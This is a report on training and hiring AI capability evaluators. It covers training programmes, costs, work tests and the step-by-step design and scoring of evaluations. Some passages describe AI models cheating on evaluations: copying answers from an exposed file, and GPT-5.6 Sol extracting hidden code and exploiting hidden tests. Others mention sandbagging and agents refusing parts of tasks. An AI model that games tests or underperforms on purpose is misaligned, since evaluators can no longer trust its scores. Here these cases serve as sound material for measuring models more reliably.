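In 2023, METR ran a bounty for evaluation tasks, an open offer to pay anyone who produced work of a stated kind and quality. Its recruitment page from around that time presented the bounty as a way for people to find out whether they would like the work, and said METR might consider especially strong contributors for a full-time role. This opened a route for people without the usual credentials, since METR could judge the tasks they had built. The offer is not evidence that many contributors got jobs.

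An employer learns more about someone from a contract than from a short trial because it can see how they handle criticism, deadlines and their own mistakes. METR had already seen the work of the infrastructure contractors it hired full-time in 2026, so they were probably less risky hires than strangers would have been after a two-day trial. Infrastructure suits this approach because a contractor can improve one part of the system without leading an evaluation. A contract to lead research would be harder to arrange if an AI developer restricted who could see its model.

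Contracts can also exclude good candidates. An engineer with children and a permanent job may be unwilling to accept three months of uncertain work, and a foreign candidate's visa may not allow it. A group that hires mainly from its contractors should also let candidates apply directly for employment.

### A sample work test

This three-hour test for researchers and engineers uses an evaluation task in which an agent must repair a faulty payroll program. The candidate receives the task, the code that runs and scores it, and transcripts of ten attempts by one model, which are full records of what the model wrote and did. The scoring code marked six of the attempts as successes.

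The test's designer has planted three faults. The agent can open the file with the correct answers, the scoring code rejects a correct number if the agent formats it differently, and the time limit is too short for the agent to install software it needs.

| Part | Time | Points | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the task | 75 minutes | 40 | 8 for finding each fault, 10 for fixing all three without creating new ones, 6 for checking that a correct solution passes and an empty one fails |
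| Read ten transcripts | 60 minutes | 30 | 3 for each attempt that the candidate classifies correctly, with evidence from the transcript |
| State what the result does not show | 45 minutes | 30 | 10 for the uncertainty in the score, 10 for the limits of using a single task, 5 each for two other limits |

Four of the six reported successes are genuine, and in the other two the model copied the answers. Of the four reported failures, one was correct but used a different number format, one ran out of time during installation, and two contain real mistakes. The ten attempts therefore include five genuine successes, two genuine failures and three that the planted faults made inconclusive. Without the faults, the score would be between 50% and 80%, depending on how many of those three would have succeeded.

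A candidate who drops the spoiled attempts and reports five out of seven, or 71%, should lose points for ignoring the uncertainty. That figure assumes that the spoiled attempts would have gone like the others, but a model may look for the answers mainly when it is struggling. The best response gives the range and recommends running the repaired task again. It also explains that one payroll program cannot measure general programming ability. The result is also limited because there is no human baseline and a better harness might raise the score.

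The group should require at least 60 points in total and at least 15 in the last part. Without the second rule, a strong programmer could pass without understanding what the result means. Candidates may use AI tools, since they would use them at work, but should then explain their answers in a 20-minute interview. Before using the test, the group should try it on its own staff and revise it if good evaluators fail. For a biologist, the designer could replace the code repair task with one that involves fixing a faulty scoring guide for laboratory questions.

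### Experienced applicants who do not get in

Zurek found many routes into AI safety for young researchers but few for experienced people. She expects technical research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, but employers struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise them. Her anecdotal evidence suggests many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet employers' expectations. Employers filling senior operations posts often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who are less committed to the field's aims.

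The evidence for this picture is thin. Zurek collected posts and documents in April 2026, when she was new to AI safety. She relied heavily on a few prolific sources, especially MATS, a large research training programme. Her acceptance rates rely heavily on her own unpublished research. Her five interviews with senior professionals covered operations, not technical evaluation, and she had no reliable current estimate of how many people work in AI safety. Her evidence also doesn't show how many experienced engineers, biologists or auditors have applied to evaluators and failed to get in.

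It is also unclear why employers reject them. Some applicants may lack necessary skills or knowledge of the field. Others may have the skills but describe them in ways employers don't recognise, or lack references from people employers trust. Applicants may not be able to tell which of these applies to them. Apollo, for example, gives no feedback on CVs or screening calls, although it lets people apply again after six months.

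An employer could test this by randomly choosing 20 experienced applicants it rejected on their CVs and paying them to do its usual work test. Staff would then mark their answers alongside those of applicants who passed the CV stage, with all names removed. At the prices above, this would cost about $10,000. If the rejected applicants did about as well as the others, the employer would have good reason to change how it reads CVs.

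## Choosing a training format

People who could not yet pass an evaluator's work test can choose from many training programmes, but most of these prepare people for AI safety research in general. Anyone who wants more evaluators therefore needs to know how much evaluation each programme involves, how much time it takes from senior staff and where its graduates go on to work.

### Six formats and what they cost

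A hackathon is a short event where teams build or write something by a deadline. A resident works inside an evaluation organisation on its projects. The lengths and entry levels below are typical.

| Format | Length | Entry level | Typical output | Shortage it can relieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading course | 30 hours | Basic knowledge of how language models work | Written exercises | People who know the job exists |
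| Hackathon | 2–3 days | Beginners, with a programmer in each team | Short report or rough prototype | Candidates with work to show |
| Library contribution | 4–8 weeks, part time | Some software engineering | An evaluation that others can run | Reusable tests and junior engineers |
| Bootcamp | 9 days to 5 weeks | Good programming | Exercises and a small project | Engineers who know machine learning |
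| Mentored fellowship | 3 months, often extended | Able to do research with guidance | Paper or tool | Junior researchers |
| Residency | 6–12 months | Professional experience | Part of a real evaluation | Future project leads |

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters examined 17 programmes and found only one that published its full cost per outcome, so the costs below are invented. They assume that organisers and teachers cost $100 an hour and senior researchers $200. They also include housing, stipends and computing. The fellowship lasts 12 weeks and the residency 26.

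| Format | Organiser and teacher hours | Senior hours | Other costs | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading course | 2 | 0 | $0 | $200 |
| Hackathon | 3 | 0.5 | $50 | $450 |
| Library contribution | 4 | 8 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Five-week bootcamp | 60 | 1 | $6,000 | $12,200 |
| Mentored fellowship | 30 | 24 | $29,000 | $36,800 |
| Residency | 20 | 78 | $88,000 | $105,600 |

A residency is less expensive than it looks because the resident does useful work for the host. But it takes almost two working weeks of a senior researcher's time, compared with about an hour for a bootcamp, so a group that is short of senior time may be unable to run a residency even if it can afford one.

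### Reading courses and hackathons

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course that people take over six days or six weeks. In each of the six units, participants read and write for two to three hours, then join an expert-led, two-hour video discussion with about eight others. They need to know roughly how developers train language models, which a separate two-hour course teaches. *Technical AI Safety* covers evaluations alongside alignment, control, oversight and interpretability, which is the study of models' internal workings. Graduates should know what evaluators do, but most will not have built a test.

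Those who can code may go on to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, in which they spend 25 hours on a piece of work and discuss it weekly in a group with an expert. The work gives them something to show an employer.

According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, more than 10,000 people have taken its courses and it has raised $71 million. BlueDot also makes grants, runs in-person programmes and plans to expand, so these figures can't be used to calculate the cost of a course. Its reach helps find engineers or biologists who have never heard of evaluation work, but an evaluator that already rejects hundreds of beginners has less reason to fund more reading courses.

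Apart Research had held 45 AI safety hackathons by November 2025, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 submitted reports. If teams had four members on average, just under 40% of participants were on a team that submitted a report. *Running the Bogota Hub* describes a 2026 site where 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day submitted a report. Most of them had never done AI safety research, and the organiser had never attended a hackathon, so the format is easy to start in a new place.

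A hackathon can also supply evaluators with draft tasks. Apart used outside contributors to create hundreds of tasks for METR while looking for people to hire. Tasks written quickly still need careful checking. If an engineer needs three hours to check each one, 200 tasks take 15 working weeks, and a group without a spare engineer would build up a backlog. Since December 2024, Apart has also taken 45 hackathon participants into its Studio, a longer programme with mentoring.

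### Bootcamps

ARENA runs a five-week course in London for people who already program well in Python. Its eighth round took place in May and June 2026. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spent a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does well) and evaluations, then a week on projects. ARENA had two organisers and four teachers, some of whom taught for only part of the course.

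ARENA received 571 applications and selected about 35 people after a coding test and interviews. Eight could not attend. Of the 27 who started, 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 held a doctorate or were studying for one, but only four had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year. ARENA does not describe itself as an entry-level programme.

In the evaluations week, participants modelled threats, generated test questions with a language model, learned Inspect and built agents. Their average confidence in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10, the highest final score of the three specialist weeks. These ratings do not measure skill, however, and participants thought they could have learned the material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Some also wanted more guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including baselines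 and statistical significance. An employer could reasonably expect an ARENA graduate to help with an evaluation harness, but should still test the person's judgement about evidence.

A funder who only wants to train evaluators could pay for a version that keeps the evaluations week and replaces interpretability and reinforcement learning with two weeks of work on a real test. Participants would have time to find out why their first scores were wrong.

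Shorter and part-time courses suit people who cannot spend five weeks in London. ML4Good (2026) runs nine-day camps for about 20 people who have taken a first step into AI safety, such as completing an introductory course or attending a local group's events. Most participants pay for their own travel. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time programme for people who cannot leave a job, a degree or a family for months. The programme could reach the experienced professionals whom full-time programmes tend to exclude.

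### Contributing to an evaluation library

Inspect Evals is a public collection of evaluations written for the Inspect framework. The UK AI Security Institute works on it with Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, and outside contributors. In this kind of project, a contributor typically takes a published benchmark, rewrites it to run in the project's framework, and checks that a model gets roughly the score the benchmark's creators reported. A maintainer reviews the code and asks for changes. The contributor gets public work and a record of how they responded to criticism, and other evaluators get a test they can run.

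This format costs much less than a bootcamp and involves work that evaluators do. Its weakness is that somebody else has already chosen the question, written the tasks and decided how to score them. AI models can also do more and more of the rewriting. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that automation was raising the standard for human contributors. Supervisors should therefore ask contributors to investigate as well as translate. A contributor could read 50 failed attempts, find the tasks with wrong answer keys and estimate how much those errors change the score.

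Review time limits how many contributors this format can support. At eight hours of review per contribution, a full-time maintainer can supervise about five contributors a week. If half abandon their work after the first review, the maintainer may produce fewer finished evaluations than by writing them alone. A small qualifying task, such as fixing a known fault, would help filter out people who are unlikely to finish.

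### Fellowships and residencies

MATS matches each fellow with a mentor for about three months of research. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round. MATS used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short, then used model-graded scores to choose about 600 for the final stage. For experimental research, half the score came from research skills, 35% from technical skills and 15% from soft skills. The 600 applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 received offers. According to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*, the mentors came from organisations including Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, and fellows could extend their projects by six months or more.

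How much a fellow learns about evaluation depends mainly on the mentor. A fellow whose mentor builds tests at the UK institute gets training close to a residency, while a fellow who studies the mathematics of neural networks may never run an evaluation. A funder could pay for fellows with evaluation mentors instead of supporting the whole programme.

MATS does not pay its mentors, so their time does not appear in its budget. If each of 120 fellows takes two hours of a mentor's time a week for 12 weeks, the total is 2,880 hours, worth $576,000 at the rate above. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, wrote that strong mentors seemed much rarer than strong fellows. The supply of mentors also limits smaller programmes such as LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and more flexible ones such as SPAR, which arranges part-time remote projects that require less from the trainee.

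A residency places the trainee on a working team, much as METR's contracts did for the engineers it later hired. A good residency for a security engineer might start with three months of checking other people's tasks, then three months of running part of an evaluation. The host should decide in advance what the resident must do to get a permanent job, and tell them by the fourth month whether it expects to have a vacancy. Long placements seem to matter especially for people changing profession. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek credits six months with a mentor on the Astra Fellowship for her move into field-building, and writes that she cannot imagine an outsider making that move without something similar.

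### What the outcome figures count

On the last day of ARENA's 2026 course, six of its 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up. All six had received their offers before the course began, so this 23% is not a placement rate. Another six were in hiring processes, and ARENA reports that two of those processes started as a result of the participants' time there. Everyone who finished the course answered the last-day survey, but it was too early to tell which of the others would find work.

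According to Zurek, MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Zurek warns that less prestigious programmes may do worse. MATS's 2025 alumni survey had 123 respondents, and MATS cautions that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. In the results by cohort, 83% to 100% of respondents were at AI safety organisations and 50% to 100% were at leading AI developers, so many must count in both groups, such as members of a developer's safety team. The survey's written summary instead gives 50% to 80% or more for AI safety organisations, so none of these numbers is a reliable placement rate.

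Only two of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters examined published a response rate. One of them, MATS, reported 46% for an alumni survey. If 80% of respondents to a survey with that response rate work in AI safety, the true share of alumni who do could be anywhere from 37% to 91%, depending on how many of the alumni who didn't answer also work in the field.

BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of a course. Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role or explanation of how BlueDot calculated the figure. If it applied to all 10,000 people who have taken a course, 2,500 would have found such roles. But BlueDot elsewhere says that hundreds of its alumni are working to make AI go well. Both figures could be correct if far fewer than 10,000 people graduated, or if many impactful roles are unrelated to AI. LASR Labs claims that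 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found this figure only in recruitment posts, with no supporting report.

These figures also combine evaluators with everyone else in AI safety. A researcher who studies the neurons in AI models at a developer counts the same as someone who writes tasks for METR. Funders also can't add the programmes' successes together, because one person may attend several. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants came from AI safety jobs or other fellowships, and any who later joined MATS could be counted in its results too. Programmes could fix much of this by asking alumni, one year after they finish, for their employer, job title and share of time spent on evaluations.

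### What participants would have done otherwise

None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. In a 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but this relies on their guesses about what would have happened otherwise. In the same research, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway.

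Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety sooner. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Speed is valuable to an evaluator that needs staff this year. Kidd also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If Hobbhahn is right, Apollo's founding created more evaluation jobs than most cohorts could fill, and an average placement rate would not reflect that.

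Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, and checking 18 months later who works full time on AI safety. Programmes already hold the scores, and researchers could find many of the outcomes on public profiles. A critic with experience at ML4Good objected that the best three participants may have more impact than the rest combined, and that this method would not measure them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable, so the comparison would be more useful for deciding whether to add places than whether to close a programme.

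At MATS, a score decides only who reaches the final stage, and about one in five finalists gets an offer. Comparing applicants just above and below the score cutoff would therefore mostly compare rejected applicants with each other. It would be better to compare the last person accepted with the first person turned down on each mentor's list. Sample size is also a problem. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other end up in the field, a simple comparison needs about 95 people in each group, or nearly four ARENA cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

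A programme that clearly helps its participants' careers might add little to the field. If METR hires a fellow in place of someone equally good, the fellow benefits but METR gains nothing. Programmes could ask employers, when they hire a fellow, whom they would have hired otherwise. A programme may still make good people easier for employers to find. In the 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 21 with providing a mentor's reference.

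### From a first course to a job

A beginner could start with a reading course, try a hackathon, and then take a bootcamp and a fellowship. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical people taking this route. Some of the rates are generous guesses, and the others are real but come from programmes with different participants.

| Step | Share who take it | People left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a reading course | | 1,000 | |
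| Finish it | 80% | 800 | Invented |
| Attend a hackathon | 25% | 200 | Invented |
| Submit a report | 76% | 152 | Bogotá site |
| Start a bootcamp | 33% | 51 | Invented |
| Finish it | 96% | 49 | ARENA |
| Complete a fellowship | 50% | 24 | Invented |
| Work in AI safety | 80% | 19 | MATS |
| Work as an evaluator | 50% | 10 | Invented |

The route yields about one evaluator for every 100 entrants. At the costs above, producing ten evaluators takes $1.8 million, or about $180,000 each. If half of the ten would have become evaluators anyway, each additional evaluator costs $360,000. The route also uses about 18 weeks of senior time, enough for four evaluations by the hypothetical group described earlier.

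The result depends heavily on the bootcamp step. ARENA had 21 applicants for every person who started. If only one in 21 hackathon graduates got into a bootcamp, the route would yield one evaluator for about every 725 entrants. People who fail to get into one bootcamp can apply to others, so the actual yield is probably between these figures.

Improving the last steps is usually the best value for money. If every fellow who stayed in AI safety became an evaluator, the route would produce 19 evaluators for the same money. A fellowship could get closer to this by choosing evaluation projects and introducing fellows to evaluators before they finish. Doubling the number of people who start a reading course would also double the number of evaluators, but it would require doubling spending on every later stage.

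The number of vacancies limits how many graduates can find evaluation work, however well the courses work. The UK institute's technical staff and the staff of the four private evaluators counted earlier total about 230 people. If all five organisations doubled in size within a year, they would create roughly one job for every 9 to 11 of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship graduates that Zurek expects in 2026, and some of those jobs would be in operations. More training would then mostly increase competition for the same jobs, unless some graduates founded new evaluation organisations or had the experience to lead projects.

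Experienced people can take a shorter route. Suppose 20 security engineers each make a supervised library contribution, four of them become residents, and the host hires three. This takes less than a year and costs about $157,000 per evaluator. It also takes about 157 senior hours per hire, roughly twice as many as the beginners' route. But someone with ten years' experience may be able to lead an evaluation soon after joining, and so make up for those hours much sooner than a new graduate.

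### Fellowships funded by AI developers

Some AI developers train safety researchers themselves. Anthropic runs a fellowship called Anthropic Fellows, which BlueDot Impact lists with MATS and LASR Labs as a destination for its own alumni. Developers can offer computing power, experienced mentors and knowledge of how they build models, all of which an independent evaluator would find hard to match. But fellows who test the developer's own models during the programme are not independent evaluators, because the developer pays them and may control what they publish.

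Such a fellowship builds independent capacity if its graduates later work for outside evaluators and can use what they learned there. The fellowship agreement should let them publish their methods, take general-purpose code with them and join an evaluator without a waiting period. It should also limit confidentiality to specific secrets, because graduates who are not allowed to discuss how developers test their models would have little to teach a new employer.

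Where graduates go matters more than who paid for their training. Suppose a developer trains 20 fellows and hires 12 of them, while three others join independent evaluators. If the developer also hires two experienced staff from those evaluators that year, the evaluators gain three juniors but lose two people who could have supervised them, and would probably complete fewer evaluations. Graduates can also move further from safety work. In its 2024 analysis, MATS reported that three of its earlier alumni were working on making AI more capable, two of them on the initial training of models at Anthropic.

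A developer could reduce these problems by funding an independent programme that chooses its own fellows and mentors. The programme could publish how many graduates join the funder, other developers and outside evaluators. An evaluator that hires one of these graduates should keep them off tests of the funder's models for perhaps a year and disclose the connection afterwards. Fellows who hope to work for the funder need particular attention because they have a reason to avoid publishing anything that would embarrass it.

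## Teaching people to design, run and report an evaluation

A one-week bootcamp and a six-month residency can both teach evaluation in the same nine steps. Trainees should take one small project through all nine, because many mistakes only show up in later steps. For example, a badly written task makes the model look weak until somebody reads the record of what the model did.

| Step | Skill | Practice exercise | Usual beginner's error |
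|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the harm | Turning a worry into a statement that a test could refute | Rewrite "this model is dangerous" so that it names the user, target, tools and budget | Picking a benchmark first and deciding afterwards what it measures |
| Write tasks | Specifying exactly what counts as success | Swap tasks with another trainee, who looks for a correct solution the writer didn't expect | Accepting only the writer's own solution |
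| Build the harness | Software engineering and debugging | Solve five tasks by hand using only the agent's tools | Mistaking a missing tool for a missing ability |
| Elicit performance | Improving a setup methodically | Run ten spare tasks at three budgets and explain the differences | Tuning the setup on the tasks that will produce the final score |
| Run repeated trials | Designing experiments | Run one task 20 times, then predict the next five results | Treating five runs of one task as five different tasks |
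| Score | Writing rules that other people apply in the same way | Score 20 attempts separately from a partner, then fix the rules where the scores differ | Deciding how to treat cheating after seeing the result |
| Read transcripts | Finding out why an attempt passed or failed | Classify 20 attempts without seeing their scores | Reading only the failures |
| Quantify uncertainty | Choosing and interpreting an interval | Calculate intervals for 30 of 50, 49 of 50 and 0 of 100 | Reporting a percentage on its own |
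| Report limits | Matching the wording to the evidence | Ask a stranger which decisions the report supports | Writing "cannot" when the agent merely did not |

A hypothetical project shows how the steps fit together. Three trainees want to know whether a new model could help someone with no security training break into the computers of a small business, such as a dental practice, and steal its customer records.

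### Stating the claim and the harm

The trainees start by asking whether the model is "good at hacking". No test could settle that, so they narrow it to the claim that an agent using this model, with common hacking tools and $50 of computing per target, can break into more than half of simulated small-business networks without human help. They also decide in advance that if the whole 95% interval for the success rate is above 50%, they will advise the developer to restrict hacking requests before release.

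*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that must hold before a low score counts as evidence of safety. The evaluators must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm and must have got its best performance. A model that fails the test tasks must also be unable to do the real ones. This last assumption is doubtful for the dental practice, because a criminal could phone the receptionist and ask for a password. A model that is poor at technical break-ins but writes persuasive scripts might fail every task and still help the criminal. The trainees therefore limit their claim to technical break-ins.

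OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that the right setup depends on the kind of claim. To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably have. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack within a stated budget. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. The trainees' claim is about what the model can do, so they should not compare their score with another team's result for an older model, because a better harness alone could explain the difference.

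### Writing fair tasks

Even careful task writers make many mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, but not the tests that check its repair. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing the bad ones.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If no model could honestly solve those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark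 had little room left to show progress.

The faults were mostly of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description did not mention. For one problem, the programmers had fixed three bugs together and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

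These faults lower scores, but scores rise with contamination, which is when a model has already seen the tasks or answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while solving one it recalled a detail from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell how far the two effects cancel out.

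OpenAI recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company withdrew this recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. Software engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. The engineers were more likely to notice tests that let incomplete repairs pass. OpenAI sells coding models, so it had a reason to look for unfair tests that its models failed, but it published examples that readers can check.

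The trainees write 50 new tasks and keep them off the internet. Each task is a small simulated network containing a customer file that the agent must retrieve. Each trainee solves the tasks the other two wrote, and the writer of a task repairs it if it rejects a valid solution. If the trainees can afford it, they should also have security professionals try the tasks to provide a human baseline.

### Building the harness and eliciting performance

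*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects cases where the setup hid what an agent could do. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by more than 10%. A trainee who has solved a few tasks with the agent's own tools will find many of these problems before testing the model.

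An agent's score also depends on its budget. In a test on simulated networks, the UK AI Security Institute raised an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. When performance is still rising, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. Evaluators should also consider the cost of each success. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts, at $20 an attempt, costs an average of $400 per success, which a criminal might be willing to pay if failed attempts go unnoticed.

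The trainees improve their setup on ten spare tasks, which they exclude from the final test. The agent solves four tasks with a budget of $10 per task, seven with $50 and seven with $250. The trainees choose the $50 budget. Ten tasks are too few to prove that performance has levelled off, so their report must say that a larger budget could still raise the score.

A model may also refuse hacking tasks, which reveals little about what it could do for someone who gets around its safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators assessing misuse may need a version of the model without safety training and permission to train the model further. Trainees who don't have such a version should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

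Elicitation is hardest to judge when the concern is that a model might cause harm on its own. Evaluators testing for misuse only need to draw out as much capability as a capable criminal could, but here they would have to get close to the model's true limit. Barnett and Thiergart do not know how anyone could currently show that they had done so, partly because a model might deliberately perform badly (sandbagging).

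### Repeating and scoring the attempts

Models do not respond in the same way every time, so the trainees run each task five times, for a total of 250 runs and a cost of up to $12,500. They then need a rule for turning five attempts into one result. The choice can matter more than anything else in the project. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task:

| A task counts as passed if the agent succeeds in | Expected score |
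|---|---|
| At least one of five attempts | 99% |
| At least three of five | 68% |
| All five | 8% |

Counting any success makes sense when an attacker can keep trying, while requiring five out of five makes sense for a customer-service agent that has to be reliable. The trainees want to know what the agent can usually do, so they require three successes out of five. They write this rule down before the first run, and add that a pass obtained by cheating counts as a failure.

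The agent passes 30 of the 50 tasks, or 60%. Suppose it also succeeds in 150 of the 250 runs. A beginner might treat these runs as independent and calculate an interval of 54% to 66%. But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, because a network that is easy to enter in one run is still easy to enter in the next. Counting the 50 tasks instead of the 250 runs gives a more realistic interval of 46% to 72%.

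### Reading transcripts

Nobody can read every line of 250 long transcripts, so trainees have to learn which ones to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) suggests choosing some at random and others deliberately. Evaluators should look at passes as well as failures, and at attempts that ended in tool errors or ran close to a limit. They should also look at successes that took suspiciously few steps and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones, since these are often signs of a faulty task or a shortcut.

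The guide describes a case that would make a good classroom exercise. Evaluators ran 40 hacking challenges ten times each, and the agents scored unexpectedly low. The evaluators read transcripts and found that agents were declining important steps as too dangerous, or stopping halfway. They tried to count these refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but the search missed refusals that were worded differently. They then sorted the attempts into four categories, ranging from no refusal to never attempting the task.

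Trainees could repeat this with 40 transcripts. Suppose the keyword search flags eight, of which six are real refusals, and reading all 40 reveals 12 refusals. Three quarters of the flags are correct, but the search has found only half of the refusals. A trainee who checks only the flagged transcripts would never discover the other six. AI tools can read far more transcripts than a person, but evaluators need to check the tools' results in the same way.

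Reading transcripts can reveal errors that substantially change a benchmark's result. Kirgis and colleagues studied the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When these tasks were removed, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, counting a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. These figures imply that the agents averaged less than 2% on the faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they may have missed faults that made tasks too easy.

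The trainees find both kinds of fault in their own project. Five tasks failed because a computer in the simulated network never started. In six others, the agent found the customer file in a log that the task's setup program had left behind, so it didn't have to break into anything.

A real dental practice would have no such log, so these six passes are not evidence for the claim, even though real criminals also take shortcuts. If the agent had instead guessed a weak password where the task writer expected a more elaborate attack, the pass should count, because the same trick could work on a real business. Trainees should practise this distinction on borderline cases, where reasonable people can disagree.

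### How much the score could change

The trainees can now calculate their result in four ways:

| Treatment | Passes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first scored | 30 of 50 | 60% | 46%–72% |
| Remove the five broken tasks | 30 of 45 | 67% | 52%–79% |
| Count the six cheated passes as failures | 24 of 50 | 48% | 35%–61% |
| Do both | 24 of 45 | 53% | 39%–67% |

The whole interval is above 50% only in the second row. Trainees who looked for broken tasks but not for cheating would therefore advise the developer to restrict the model when the evidence does not support that advice. After both corrections, the test cannot show whether the agent can break into more than half of such networks. The best solution is to repair the five broken tasks, remove the log from the other six and rerun all 11. The agent has 24 honest passes and 15 genuine failures on the remaining tasks. If those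 results stand, the final score will be between 48% and 70%.

These are Wilson intervals. For a score p on n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which works well with large samples. When the pass rate is near 50%, the choice hardly matters. For 20 passes out of 50, using Wilson mainly raises the lower limit from 26% to 28%. But for 49 out of 50, the simpler formula gives an impossible upper limit of 102%, while Wilson gives a range of 90% to 99.6%.

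*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on simulated and real evaluation data. It also recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results, but no formula can correct for tasks that do not resemble the real threat.

### What 100 clean trials mean

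Beginners often mistake a result of zero for proof that something never happens. If a model behaves badly with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 3%. An evaluator who sees none in 100 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. For other numbers of trials, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

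If people used the model a million times, an incident rate of 3% would mean 30,000 incidents. A model with a rate of 0.1% would get through a 100-trial test without an incident 90% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without an incident to rule that rate out.

The trials must also be independent. If an evaluator runs ten scenarios ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the test contains ten independent trials instead of 100. The upper limit then rises from 3% to 26%.

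Large developers face the same problem. The automated tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 queries, but these came from only about 750 starting instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that this was far fewer than the model would receive in use, and that the tests were bound to miss some very rare failures.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol result

In June 2026, scoring choices made a much bigger difference to a real evaluation. METR (2026) was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it is expected to complete half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, its early submissions contained exploits that revealed information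 about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks. In the trainees' project, cheating changed the score by only 12 percentage points. A time horizon can change much more because it depends heavily on a few very long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

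Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. METR said it did not consider any of the three figures robust. This was better than quoting only 11.3 hours, even though that figure followed from METR's usual rule.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator can therefore reach a useful conclusion after a measurement fails, but readers need to know that part of the evidence came from the developer.

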